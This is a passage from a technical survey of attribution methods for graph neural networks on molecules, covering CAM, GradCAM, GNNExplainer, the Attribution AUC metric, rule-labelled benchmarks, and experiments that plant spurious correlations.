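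*SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced a way to reduce noise in such scores by averaging them over many copies of the input, each with random noise added. It works with any gradient-based method. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues combined it with Grad × Input, using 100 copies and normally distributed noise with σ = 0.15. Sarpong and Commey show that averaging the gradients is equivalent to taking the gradient of a blurred version of F, in which each output is an average over nearby inputs. Blurring smooths sharp local jumps but has less effect on long flat stretches. With σ = 0.15 on every entry, only about one noisy copy in 270 would bring the red-node detector below its cap, so 100 copies would usually include none.

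### CAM and GradCAM

Class Activation Mapping (CAM) scores the states of the nodes after message passing instead of their starting features. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced it for image networks that average their final features over the whole image before the output layer. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, adapted it and several related methods to molecules. Suppose that the readout adds up the final node states h(v) and the last layer multiplies the sum by a list of weights w. Then

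w · Σ h(v) = Σ w · h(v)

and the score of node v is its own term, w · h(v). No gradient is necessary, but the network must have a readout of this form.

GradCAM works with more kinds of networks because it replaces the weights with derivatives. To score node v at a given layer, it multiplies each number in the node's state h(v) by the derivative of the output F with respect to that number, then adds up the products, which gives h(v) · ∂F/∂h(v). Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues used one version that scores nodes at only the last message-passing layer and another that averages the scores over all message-passing layers.

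The table applies these methods to the red-node detector on the row a–b–c, without the cap, so that the output is S = 5.

| Node | Grad × Input | GradCAM, after round 1 | GradCAM, after round 2 (same as CAM) | GradCAM, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (red) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| b (grey) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| c (grey) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every column adds up to the output, but only Grad × Input singles out the red node. After one round, b's state contains the information that a is red, and b then passes it to three nodes, including itself. A high CAM or GradCAM score on b therefore shows that the output depends on b's state, which may reflect features of nodes several edges away.

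### GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer looks for a small part of the graph that is enough to produce the network's prediction. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, argued that gradients are a poor fit for edges, which are either present or absent, and that some edges matter only in combination, for example when they complete a cycle. Trying every subset of edges is impractical, since a graph with 30 edges has more than a billion subsets. GNNExplainer instead gives each edge a number between 0 and 1, called a mask value, and multiplies the edge by it. With A for the matrix of edges, M for a matrix of adjustable numbers and σ for a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, the method minimises

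−log P(predicted label | A ⊙ σ(M)) + penalties

where ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The logarithm is small when the masked graph still produces the original prediction. One penalty grows with the total of the mask values, which favours small explanations, and another is largest for values near 0.5, which pushes each edge towards 0 or 1. Gradient descent adjusts M while the network's own weights stay fixed. At the end, the edges whose values exceed a threshold form the explanation.

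A similar mask selects node features. Multiplying a feature by its mask value has no effect if the feature is 0, even though the 0 may be important, such as the 0 in the red entry of a grey node's features. Ying and colleagues therefore replaced masked features with values drawn at random from the data.

Masks produce different explanations for the two networks from the earlier example. If t and r each have a mask value, the "both" network needs both features to keep its output at 1, so both remain in the explanation. The "either" network needs only one, so the size penalty favors dropping the other. The explanation might then contain only the triangle, even though the network also responds to red nodes.

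In simple cases, masks and gradients give the same answer. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) proves this for a network whose output depends on a sum over a node's neighbours. Without the penalties, the best mask keeps exactly the edges where the neighbour's gradient times its input is positive.

### Attribution AUC

McCloskey and colleagues defined the Attribution AUC to compare networks numerically, since a heatmap shows only one molecule. For each molecule, it is the probability that a randomly chosen ground-truth atom scores higher than a randomly chosen other atom, with ties counted as half. They averaged it over all molecules in the held-out test set, positive and negative.

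Suppose a molecule has five atoms. The two atoms in the rule have scores of 0.4 and 0.1, and the other three have 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. Pairing each rule atom with each of the other three gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. The rule atom has the higher score in every pair except 0.1 and 0.3, so the Attribution AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Attribution AUC depends only on the order of the atoms' scores. In McCloskey and colleagues' example for the rule "phenyl", the six ring atoms score from 0.29 down to 0.07, and the highest-scoring atom outside the ring scores 0.03. The Attribution AUC is 1.0, although some ring atoms score far closer to the atoms outside the ring than to the highest-scoring ring atom.

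The measure can also understate reliance on a spurious feature that occupies a single node. For example, a graph of 23 nodes might contain a triangle and, elsewhere, one red node. If the triangle's nodes get scores of 1/6 each in the "both" network, the red node gets 1/2 and all others get 0, then each triangle node scores higher than 19 of the 20 nodes outside the triangle, and the Attribution AUC is 0.95. The pure red-node detector would get 0.475, because each triangle node ties with 19 nodes and scores lower than the red one. A network can therefore have a value near 1 and still fail whenever the red node is missing, so the highest-scoring nodes outside the rule should be checked separately.

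The Attribution AUC compares attribution scores with the rule, so it does not measure whether a method is faithful to the network. If a network relies on a red node outside the rule, a faithful method should score that node highly, which lowers the AUC. A low AUC can also result from a method that misrepresents the network.

### "Or" rules and repeated fragments

The ground truth is ambiguous when a molecule satisfies the rule in more than one way. Under the rule "phenyl or alkyne or alcohol", for example, a network could respond to any of seven combinations of groups in a molecule that contains all three. McCloskey and colleagues computed the Attribution AUC for each combination and kept the highest. They did the same when a fragment occurred more than once, so a molecule with two phenyl rings has three possible sets of ground-truth atoms: the first ring, the second ring, or both.

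Taking the maximum avoids penalising a network for ignoring a redundant fragment, but it also raises the expected score of random attributions. Suppose the rule is "fluoride" and two of a molecule's five atoms are fluorine. If the atoms are scored at random, the higher-scoring fluorine outranks three of the other four atoms on average, so the expected Attribution AUC is 0.75 instead of 0.5.

### Fragments that must be absent

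Some rules forbid a fragment, as in "carbonyl and no phenyl". A network that follows this rule should give a phenyl ring negative scores, because the ring lowers the output. McCloskey and colleagues therefore computed one value for the required fragments, using the scores as they were, and another for the forbidden fragments, after multiplying all scores by −1 so that the most negative atoms ranked highest. The molecule's Attribution AUC is the average of the two.

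This works only if the method keeps negative scores. The gradient maps of Pope and colleagues and the standard GradCAM formula for images both discard them, so a forbidden fragment would get a score of 0, just like an irrelevant one. *Unveiling Molecular Moieties through Hierarchical Grad-CAM Graph Explainability* (2024) uses GradCAM without discarding negative scores, for a task in which molecules are either active or inactive.

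Attributing a prediction is harder when the rule depends on a fragment being absent. Under the rule "no primary amine", a molecule without one is positive, but none of its atoms makes it so. The molecule therefore has no ground-truth atoms to compare with the others, and an Attribution AUC can't be computed. The all-zero baseline has no amine either, so a network that applied the rule to it would output 1 for both the baseline and the molecule, and the scores would add up to 0. But if training has fixed the baseline output at 0.5, the scores must add up to 0.5, so atoms that the rule doesn't mention can have positive scores even if the network follows the rule on every real molecule. To test whether the network responds to the absence of an amine, the experimenter can add one to the molecule and see whether the output falls.

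## What did experiments on molecules labelled by known rules find?

In 2019, McCloskey and colleagues published an experiment with 16 chemical rules. Their networks had AUCs close to 1.0, but the attributions often fell on atoms outside the rule. Small edits to those atoms produced molecules that the networks misclassified. Later experiments had more mixed results, and in one from 2025 the networks seem to have followed most of the simpler rules.

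### Sixteen rules and two networks

Each rule combines up to four of ten chemical fragments using "and", "or" and "no", as in "naphthalene and no primary amine". McCloskey and colleagues' 2018 preprint lists the search pattern for each fragment, and some patterns are narrower or broader than their names suggest. The phenyl pattern requires a hydrogen on five of the six ring carbons, so a benzene ring with two attachments doesn't count. The alcohol pattern matches any OH group, including the one in a carboxylic acid. To get every label right, a network has to learn these patterns, even where they differ from what chemists mean by the names.

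The molecules came from Zinc12, a free database of compounds for computer screening. Each rule had 1,200 molecules for every combination of present and absent fragments, so a rule with one fragment had 2,400 molecules and a rule with four had 19,200. For "primary amine and ether and phenyl", only the combination with all three fragments is positive, which gives 1,200 positives and 8,400 negatives.

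They trained two networks on each dataset, a graph convolution network from 2016 and the message-passing neural network (MPNN) of Gilmer and colleagues. Each network trained for about an hour on one graphics processor. The table shows ten of the 16 rules, with attributions from Integrated Gradients.

| Rule | Graph convolution: Model AUC | Graph convolution: Attribution AUC | MPNN: Model AUC | MPNN: Attribution AUC |
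|---|---|---|---|---|
| phenyl | 0.995 | 0.98 | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| no primary amine | 1.000 | 0.97 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| naphthalene and no primary amine | 0.999 | 0.89 | 1.000 | 0.77 |
| fluoride and carbonyl | 1.000 | 0.77 | 1.000 | 0.61 |
| unbranched alkane and carbonyl | 1.000 | 0.79 | 1.000 | 0.83 |
| fluoride and alcohol and no alkene | 1.000 | 0.93 | 0.990 | 0.90 |
| primary amine and ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.990 | 0.60 |
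| alcohol and no fluoride and no ether | 1.000 | 0.88 | 1.000 | 0.85 |
| fluoride and unbranched alkane and (primary amine or no alcohol) | 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.940 | 0.66 |
| unbranched alkane and no ether and primary amine and carbonyl | 0.996 | 0.76 | 0.980 | 0.62 |

These figures are the same in the preprint and the accepted journal manuscript. Both versions number the patterns from 0, so their text refers to "primary amine and ether and phenyl", in the tenth row of the table, as logic 9.

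For that rule, the held-out tenth of the data has about 120 positives and 840 negatives, which form roughly 100,000 positive-negative pairs. A Model AUC of 0.995 means the graph convolution network ranked only about 500 of these pairs in the wrong order. An Attribution AUC of 0.70 means an atom outside the rule outranked an atom in the rule about 30% of the time.

McCloskey and colleagues observe that the Attribution AUC declines as the rules become more complicated. They don't give averages, but based on their full table, graph convolution averaged about 0.98 for rules with one fragment, 0.84 for two, 0.84 for three and 0.72 for four. The MPNN averaged above 0.99 for one fragment, then 0.78, 0.80 and 0.67. Each average covers only four rules, and the values vary widely among rules with the same number of fragments. With three fragments, graph convolution had 0.93 on one rule and 0.70 on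 another, so the number of fragments can't be the only cause of the differences.

### The edited molecules

McCloskey and colleagues tested whether the low Attribution AUCs were due to the networks or the attribution method. They examined molecules that a network had classified correctly but whose Attribution AUC was low, and identified atoms that had high attribution scores but were not part of the rule. They then changed those atoms in a way that kept the correct label the same and ran the network again.

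One of these molecules satisfied the rule "primary amine and ether and phenyl", and the network gave it a score of 0.97. Several atoms in its ring structures had high attributions that the rule could not explain. McCloskey and colleagues changed those atoms and inserted an extra carbon between them and the amine. The new molecule still contained all three fragments, but the network gave it a score of 0.20, a negative prediction.

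The other example satisfied "fluoride and unbranched alkane and (primary amine or no alcohol)" and also scored 0.97. The misplaced attribution was on the carbon of a carbonyl group, which is not part of this rule. McCloskey and colleagues replaced the group's carbon-oxygen double bond with a single bond. The edited molecule still satisfied the rule, but its score fell to 0.018.

Neither edit isolates the feature responsible. The first edit changed the rings and moved the amine further from them, and either change could have lowered the score. The second edit may have created an alcohol, because an oxygen with only a single bond to carbon normally bonds to a hydrogen as well. The rule allows an alcohol if the molecule also has a primary amine. A network that had learned to reject alcohols without learning this exception would fail in the same way, even if it did not rely on the carbonyl.

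McCloskey and colleagues inspected a few edits of a few molecules by hand and found at least one edit of this kind for every rule that lacked a high Attribution AUC. This suggests that failures are easy to find when attributions guide the search. But they don't say how many edits they tried, so the error rate can't be estimated from these examples. They also don't describe an equally thorough search on the rules with a high Attribution AUC, where such edits might exist too.

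### The Zinc+2 test set

McCloskey and colleagues also ran a larger test in which a program generated the edits, so nobody had to choose them by hand. For each rule, the program started with the held-out molecules and added or removed one atom or bond in nearly every way that chemical valence permits, then did the same to the results. The molecules in the resulting test set, called Zinc+2, are at most two edits away from a held-out one. Zinc+2 is about 5,000 times larger than the original test set, so a rule with three fragments has nearly five million test molecules.

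McCloskey and colleagues report the model AUCs for this set in their accepted manuscript. The averages in the last row are over all 16 rules.

| Rule | Graph convolution: Zinc | Graph convolution: Zinc+2 | MPNN: Zinc | MPNN: Zinc+2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phenyl | 0.995 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| no primary amine | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.944 |
| fluoride and carbonyl | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
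| unbranched alkane and carbonyl | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.921 |
| primary amine and ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.915 |
| fluoride and unbranched alkane and (primary amine or no alcohol) | 0.999 | 0.947 | 0.940 | 0.869 |
| unbranched alkane and no ether and primary amine and carbonyl | 0.996 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.812 |
| Average of all 16 rules | 0.998 | 0.987 | 0.993 | 0.959 |

The two architectures had similar Model AUCs on the original test sets for 15 of the 16 rules, but on Zinc+2 the MPNN did clearly worse on several rules. McCloskey and colleagues interpret even the small drops as evidence of some bias in the original data.

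Zinc+2 is still a mild test because two edits leave most of a molecule unchanged. If a network relies on a fragment that tends to accompany the real cause, most edits affect neither the fragment nor the cause, and the network's prediction stays correct. This may be why graph convolution lost only 0.003 on the rule "primary amine and ether and phenyl", even though a hand-picked edit had moved a score for that rule from 0.97 to 0.20. Such failures can be rare among all small edits and still be easy to find by using the attributions as a guide.

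The Attribution AUC only loosely predicts the results on Zinc+2. On "fluoride and carbonyl", the MPNN had an Attribution AUC of 0.61 but a Zinc+2 AUC of 0.999. On "no primary amine", it had a perfect Attribution AUC but a Zinc+2 AUC of 0.944. Across the 16 rules, the correlation between the two measures is about 0.47 for each architecture, and much of that comes from one or two rules with low values on both. The table gives only one value per rule and network and doesn't show how much the values vary when training is repeated, so small differences may not mean much.

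### Testing a hypothesis about a real protein

McCloskey and colleagues also proposed a way to use rule-generated labels on real datasets. A chemist who suspects that certain fragments cause binding writes this hypothesis as a rule, relabels the molecules from the binding tests with it, and trains a network on the new labels. The chemist then checks whether the attributions highlight the fragments in the rule. If they don't, the molecules probably contain regularities that let a network score well without learning the rule, and the same regularities could mislead a network trained on the laboratory results. If they do, the network can learn this mechanism from these molecules, but this doesn't confirm the hypothesis, because the test doesn't use the laboratory results.

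They applied this test to ADRB2, a human receptor for adrenaline, using molecules from DUD-E, a collection of known binders and presumed non-binders for evaluating screening methods. The hypothesis was that a molecule binds if it has a benzene ring with a two-carbon chain leading to a positively charged secondary amine (NH2+, a nitrogen with two hydrogens). This rule labelled 934 molecules positive and 14,290 negative. A graph convolution network had a Model AUC of 1.0 on the held-out tenth of the data, but its Attribution AUC was 0.11.

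An Attribution AUC below 0.5 means that atoms in the rule tend to score lower than the other atoms. The attributions consistently highlighted only the NH2+ group, but the rule refers to nine non-hydrogen atoms (six in the ring, two in the chain and the nitrogen). If the nitrogen scored above every atom outside the rule and the other eight scored below them all, the Attribution AUC would be 1/9, or about 0.11. If those eight tied with the atoms outside the rule instead, it would be 5/9, or about 0.56. The low figure therefore suggests that the ring and chain scored lower than the rest of the molecule, although other patterns of scores could produce the same average over many molecules.

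McCloskey and colleagues used this observation to find a molecule that the network misclassified. They made a small change to a positive molecule that the network had scored 0.999. The changed molecule no longer satisfied the rule, but the network still scored it 0.995.

The search pattern in the preprint by McCloskey and colleagues may help explain the result. It matches any molecule that contains both the ring and the chain with its amine, even if the two are not connected. Benzene rings are very common in drug-like molecules, so the charged amine alone may give the correct label for almost every molecule in the data. A network that responded only to the amine would be using an incomplete version of the rule, not necessarily a spurious feature, but its errors could mislead a chemist just as badly.

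### Counting atoms and finding amides

Matveieva and Polishchuk (2021), in *Benchmarks for interpretation of QSAR models*, extended the approach to numerical labels. (QSAR models predict a molecule's properties from its structure.) They built six datasets of about 7,000 training and 3,000 test molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds. The label is the number of nitrogen atoms in one dataset and the number of nitrogens minus the number of oxygens in another. To limit spurious features, they sampled each set several times and kept the version in which the relevant atoms had the weakest correlations with other elements.

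They scored each atom by deleting it from the input and measuring how much the prediction changed. They argued that the Attribution AUC is too lenient, because rule atoms that rank near the top raise it almost as much as those that rank first. For a molecule with n rule atoms, their stricter top-n score is the share of the n highest-scoring atoms that belong to the rule.

On the nitrogen count, a graph convolution network had an R² of 0.97, where 1 means perfect prediction, and a top-n score of 0.89. On nitrogens minus oxygens, it predicted as well as two older methods but ranked the atoms much worse:

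| Model for nitrogens minus oxygens | R² on the test set | Top-n score for nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
| Partial least squares on counts of atom pairs | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Gradient boosting on counts of atom pairs | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Graph convolution | 0.97 | 0.62 |

Many of the wrongly ranked atoms were neighbours of the right ones, such as a carbon attached to a nitrogen. Others were carbons in aromatic rings, far from any nitrogen.

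Matveieva and Polishchuk also made about 300,000 edited molecules for each task by replacing groups of up to three atoms. Their most accurate models lost little or no accuracy on these molecules, unlike some of the networks that McCloskey and colleagues tested. On the nitrogen count, the R² of graph convolution fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. To explain the poor ranking, Matveieva and Polishchuk suggest that deleting atoms may not suit graph convolution networks, or that these networks may build complicated features that correlate with the right atoms.

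Scoring atoms by deleting them can itself lower the top-n score, as results on another dataset show. In this dataset, a molecule is positive if it contains at least one amide group (a nitrogen attached to a carbonyl). Graph convolution had a top-n score of 0.98 on molecules with one amide, but 0.56 on those with two. Deleting an atom from one of two amides leaves the other intact, so the output of even a network that follows the rule perfectly should barely change, and the deleted atom gets a score near 0.

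The hardest of the six tasks depended on three-dimensional shape. A molecule was positive if it could fold so that a hydrogen-bond donor and a hydrogen-bond acceptor were 9 to 10 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The graph convolution network received no coordinates. It placed 33% of the correct atoms among its two highest-scoring atoms and 50% among its top five. The best model, gradient boosting on atom pairs, placed 54% in the top two and 77% in the top five. Its features included the number of bonds between two atoms, up to 30, which can partly substitute for distance in space. The graph convolution network's two layers have a much shorter range.

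### Rules that involve a protein

Binding depends on the protein as well as the molecule. Hadfield, Scantlebury and Deane (2023), in *Exploring the ability of machine learning-based virtual screening models*, represented the protein by random points around each molecule and labelled every point as a hydrogen-bond donor or acceptor. Under the simpler of their two rules, the molecule binds if one of its own donors or acceptors is within 4 ångströms of a point of the opposite type.

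The first experiment used 10,000 molecules from the Zinc database. Because the points were random, the molecule alone should be almost useless for predicting the label. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, confirmed this with 52% accuracy when it did not have the points as input.

Hadfield and colleagues then recreated a bias found in real data from DUD-E, where a model can distinguish binders from non-binders without any information about the protein. For molecules from five DUD-E datasets, they redrew the random points, up to 100 times, until the rule gave each molecule its original DUD-E label. The rule still determined every label, but a random forest could now predict the labels without the points, with 98% to 99% accuracy when binders and non-binders were equally common. They did the same with five datasets from LIT-PCBA, another collection, where the bias was weaker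 and this accuracy was roughly 70% to 80%.

One study tested the attributions of PointVS, a GNN that takes the 3D positions of atoms as input, on 500 separate examples of binding. It scored atoms by deleting them, as Matveieva and Polishchuk did.

| Source of the training molecules | Attribution AUC of PointVS | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Zinc | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| DUD-E, five datasets | 0.61 to 0.84 | 0.74 |
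| LIT-PCBA, five datasets | 0.70 to 0.93 | 0.84 |

Attributions were worse on average with the strong bias in DUD-E, while the weaker bias in LIT-PCBA made little difference overall. Hadfield and colleagues conclude that such biases impair a model's ability to identify the atoms responsible for binding. But class imbalance could also have made the rule harder to learn, since only 2% to 7% of the molecules in the DUD-E datasets were binders, compared with about half of those from Zinc. PointVS reached 0.93 on the LIT-PCBA dataset with by far the most even balance, at 39% or 61% binders.

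### Seven tasks in 2025

*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 50,000 ChEMBL molecules with seven yes-or-no tasks. Three of the tasks are to detect boron, phosphorus and halogen atoms, respectively. The other four are to detect an indole (a particular pair of fused rings), any of 480 patterns called PAINS that often cause false results in laboratory screens, more than four rings, and a ring with more than six atoms.

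The experiments measured predictions with the F1 score, which is high only if a network finds most of the positives and rarely labels a negative as positive. The best network was GIN, an architecture by Xu and colleagues. Its F1, averaged over the two classes and weighted by their size, was between 98% and 100% on five tasks and 93% on the other two, PAINS and large rings.

GIN's 93% for large rings is only slightly above the 92% or so that a network would score on this measure by always answering "no", since only 5.7% of the molecules have a large ring. When both classes count equally, GIN's F1 was 70%, and the two averages together imply an F1 of only about 44% on molecules with a large ring. Class imbalance is a simpler reason than a spurious feature for a high score to accompany poor performance on the rule.

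To check whether the networks relied on the right atoms, Proszewska and colleagues replaced those atoms with carbon and kept the original labels. A network that follows the rule should now miss the positives, so its F1 should fall to about 0.

| Task | F1 on the original molecules | F1 after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| boron | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| phosphorus | 99.9% | 0.9% |
| halogens | 100.0% | 0.2% |
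| indole | 99.3% | 8.6% |
| PAINS | 94.0% | 39.6% |

The PAINS result implies that the network still classified about a quarter of the altered positives as positive. It may have responded to something outside the patterns, or to ring shape, which remains when carbon replaces the other atoms.

A network that required both boron and some fragment that usually accompanies it would pass this test, because replacing the boron would turn its prediction negative. But Proszewska and colleagues also made artificial molecules by combining atoms at random, which should break most of the correlations found in real molecules. GIN classified 98% to 100% of them correctly in the boron, phosphorus, halogen and indole tasks. A network that also needed an accompanying fragment would probably have misclassified many of them. For these four tasks, the results are therefore much stronger evidence that GIN follows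 the rule than a high score on a random split would be.

The attributions were still far from perfect. Integrated Gradients had an average Attribution AUC of 0.85 on molecules that contained the pattern. Proszewska and colleagues expected roughly even scores in molecules without it, but Integrated Gradients produced scores with no outliers in only 39% of them. PGMExplainer, which models how predictions depend on the input features, did so in 98%, but its Attribution AUC was 0.76.

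Some of these errors could come from molecules that the network classified wrongly. In one test, *Interpreting Neural Network Models for Toxicity Prediction by Extracting Learned Chemical Features* uses labels from Derek Nexus, a program that flags fragments linked to toxicity. It separates the toxic compounds that the network detected from those it missed, because the attributions for a missed compound can't be expected to match the true cause. Proszewska and colleagues repeated their evaluation using only correct predictions, and the results barely changed for almost all methods. They mostly blame the attribution methods, but acknowledge they can't fully guarantee that the network relies only on the intended atoms.

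The 2025 benchmark's results don't contradict those of McCloskey and colleagues, whose networks also had high Attribution AUCs on rules with a single fragment. Those networks had low AUCs mainly when a rule combined several fragments, and none of the benchmark's seven tasks requires two different fragments to be present together.

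## What happens when a misleading correlation is planted on purpose?

An experimenter who plants a misleading correlation knows which feature it involves and controls its strength. In the experiments on real molecules, nobody knew beforehand which fragments tended to accompany the ones in the rule, so McCloskey and colleagues had to infer possible spurious features from attributions and from edits that changed a prediction. With a planted correlation, training networks at several strengths shows how their reliance on the feature grows, and a network trained without the correlation shows which errors occur anyway. Stronger correlations would probably have more effect. For networks that don't process graphs, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut is easier to learn when it matches the true label more often. The purple and cyan nodes of Younesian and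 colleagues were present in every training graph, so they show the effect of one extreme strength but not how reliance grows.

### A second fragment in the positive molecules

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues used molecules from the Zinc database to plant a correlation between two chemical fragments, P and Q. The label depends on P alone. Half of the training molecules contain neither fragment and are negative. The other half contain P and are positive, and the experimenters gradually raised the share of these that also contain Q. Q therefore never appears without P in the training data. They did this for five pairs of fragments.

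If 90% of the positives contain Q, the other 10% are the conflicting examples, and they make up 5% of the training set. A network that detects only Q then gets 95% of the training labels right. If every positive contains Q, no examples conflict, and the labels fit four rules equally well: "P", "Q", "P and Q" and "P or Q".

According to the figure caption, the experiment used two test sets. Both included molecules with neither fragment. The first added molecules with P but not Q, and the second added molecules with both. As the share of Q in training rose, the networks got worse at identifying P and better at predicting whether both fragments were present, a task for which they had never received labels. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues describe this second change as a rise from random to highly accurate. In their plotted example, which uses CAM on a graph convolutional network (GCN), the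 attributions also came to match the atoms of the two fragments better.

A start at random is puzzling, as the Model AUCs of four idealised networks show:

| The network outputs a positive for | P without Q, against neither | Both, against neither | Both, against P without Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| P and Q together | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| P or Q | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

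A network that follows P should score 1.0 on the second test set from the beginning. A starting score of 0.5 fits the comparison in the last column better, and the main text describes the test sets as containing only molecules with both fragments or with P alone. On either description, the falling score on the first task and the rising score on the second are what one would expect if the networks increasingly require Q.

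These tests can't distinguish a network that detects only Q from one that requires both fragments, since the second and third rows of the table are identical. Molecules with Q but not P would distinguish them. The first network would wrongly accept all of these molecules, and the other would reject them.

### The PARC score

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues wanted to know whether attribution methods reveal such a change. They trained networks with different shares of Q and measured two things for each: the Model AUC for predicting the presence of both fragments, and the Attribution AUC with the atoms of both fragments as the ground truth. The performance-attribution relative correlation (PARC) is Kendall's tau between the two measures, which compares the networks in pairs:

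τ = (pairs in the same order on both measures − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose four networks have Model AUCs of 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95, and Attribution AUCs of 0.60, 0.58, 0.75 and 0.80. Of the six possible pairs of networks, five are in the same order on both measures and one, the first two networks, is in the opposite order, so the PARC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A value of 1 means better performance always goes with better attribution, and a value near 0 means the two are unrelated.

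Over ten runs, CAM and Integrated Gradients had consistently high PARC scores across fragments and architectures, except on Graph Nets, an architecture that also keeps a state vector for the whole graph. On Graph Nets, the best method depended on the task. With Graph Nets excluded, about half of the pairwise comparisons between methods were statistically significant, so the ranking is less certain than it appears from the averages.

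Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues also ran an experiment with no planted feature, in which they shuffled the labels of between 0% and 100% of the training molecules. CAM again had the highest PARC overall. For a GCN trained to detect benzene, CAM's Attribution AUC closely followed the network's performance, but Grad × Input's did not.

PARC uses only the order of the values. Attribution AUCs of 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.54 would give a perfect score if they rose with performance, although attributions that weak would be of little use to a chemist. PARC can also penalise a faithful method. Suppose P and Q have the same number of atoms and a network responds only to P. A faithful method ranks the atoms of P first and gives all other atoms 0, so half of the ground-truth atoms rank above every atom outside the ground truth and the other half tie with those atoms. The Attribution AUC is ½ × 1 + ½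 × ½ = 0.75. A network that responds only to Q also gets 0.75, so a complete switch from P to Q would leave the Attribution AUC unchanged. The rise that Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues observed therefore suggests that their networks began to use Q while still using P.

### Which methods and architectures did best

The same study compared attribution methods on networks trained without a planted correlation. For each combination of architecture, method and task, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues tried 195 configurations and kept the 10% that performed best on the test set, all of which scored above 95%. The tasks included four of McCloskey and colleagues' molecular rules, a formula for solubility that gives each atom a known weight, and three tasks about the roles of nodes in motifs.

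CAM and Integrated Gradients matched the ground truth best, with a significant difference in 90% of pairwise comparisons. They also varied least between configurations. GCNs had the highest average attribution accuracy of the architectures, but only about a third of the comparisons between architectures were significant. Graph Nets varied widely, possibly because their vector for the whole graph can hold information that would otherwise stay with individual nodes.

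The weights that a graph attention network (GAT) gives to neighbours performed poorly as importance scores. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues averaged the weights over the layers and split each edge's weight equally between its two nodes. They tested only this conversion, with a single set of attention weights per layer, so another conversion might do better. But most other attribution methods also did worse on GATs than on the other architectures.

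GradCAM did best on graphs that have edges but no informative node features. Its lead over Integrated Gradients makes sense, because in this study Integrated Gradients could only divide up the effect of node and edge types.

Attribution accuracy also fell late in training, even without overfitting, and the timing was unrelated to how well the networks generalised. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues report this anecdotally and did not investigate it in detail. It could mean either that the networks came to rely on other atoms or that the attribution methods described the networks less well. In both cases, a test score would be a poor guide to when to stop training if the aim is to learn which atoms matter. Regularisation, which constrains a network's weights to prevent overfitting, also affected attribution accuracy on some tasks independently of predictive performance.

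### The Spurious-Motif benchmark

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, planted a correlation between two parts of an artificial graph. Each graph consists of a motif (a cycle, a house or a crane) attached to a larger base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel). The motif alone determines which of the three classes the graph belongs to. In the training data, each type of motif has a matching type of base. If C is the number of the motif type and S the number of the base type, both from 0 to 2, the program picks the motif at random and then picks the base with probability

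P(S) = b if S = C, and (1 − b)/2 for each of the two other values of S

With b = 1/3, all three bases are equally likely, so the class can't be predicted from the base. With b = 0.9, the matching base has probability 90% and the other two have 5% each, so 10% of the graphs are conflicting. For each value of b, the benchmark has 18,000 graphs, split into 9,000 for training, 3,000 for validation and 6,000 for testing. A training set with b = 0.9 therefore contains about 900 conflicting graphs. In the test set, the program attaches bases to motifs at random, so about 4,000 of the 6,000 graphs are conflicting.

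The table gives the accuracy of ordinary training, which simply minimises the average error on the training set.

| b in training | Conflicting graphs in training | Training accuracy from the base alone | Test accuracy of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (balanced) | 66.7% | 33.3% | 43.0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 39.7% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 70% | 38.9% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 90% | 33.6% |

Accuracy falls as b, the strength of the planted correlation, rises, as expected if the networks rely more on the base. But the planted correlation accounts for only part of the poor performance. Even with balanced training data, accuracy was just 43%, where guessing gives 33.3%. Raising b to 0.9 lowered it by another 9.4 percentage points. The test graphs are much larger than the training graphs, with 88.7 nodes on average against 25.4, and the node features are random numbers. Because the readout averages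 over all nodes, a five-node house makes up about 20% of the average in a typical training graph but less than 6% in a typical test graph.

The result at b = 0.9 is also ambiguous. A network that uses only the base would score 33.3%, because the base matches in a third of the test graphs, and a network that guesses at random would score about the same. Measuring accuracy separately on matching and conflicting graphs would distinguish them. The first network would score 100% on matching graphs and 0% on conflicting ones, while the second would score about 33% on both.

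Wu and colleagues used a validation set without the planted correlation to decide when to stop training. Training therefore stopped once performance on unbiased graphs no longer improved, which probably made the networks look less dependent on the base than they would have with a validation set that had the same correlation as the training data.

They also checked which parts of the graph received the most weight in networks with a built-in attention layer. Of the five highest-ranked parts, about 18% belonged to the motif for the balanced data and for b = 0.5 and 0.7, and 13% for b = 0.9. Most of the highest-ranked parts were outside the motif even without a planted correlation, so the motif's low share at b = 0.9 is weak evidence that the networks relied on the base.

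A related benchmark, GOODMotif, tests a change of base and a change of size separately. *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary training reaches 68.7% accuracy when the base changes and 51.7% when the size changes. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from Spurious-Motif because the data differ, but they support the view that a change in graph size alone can greatly reduce accuracy.

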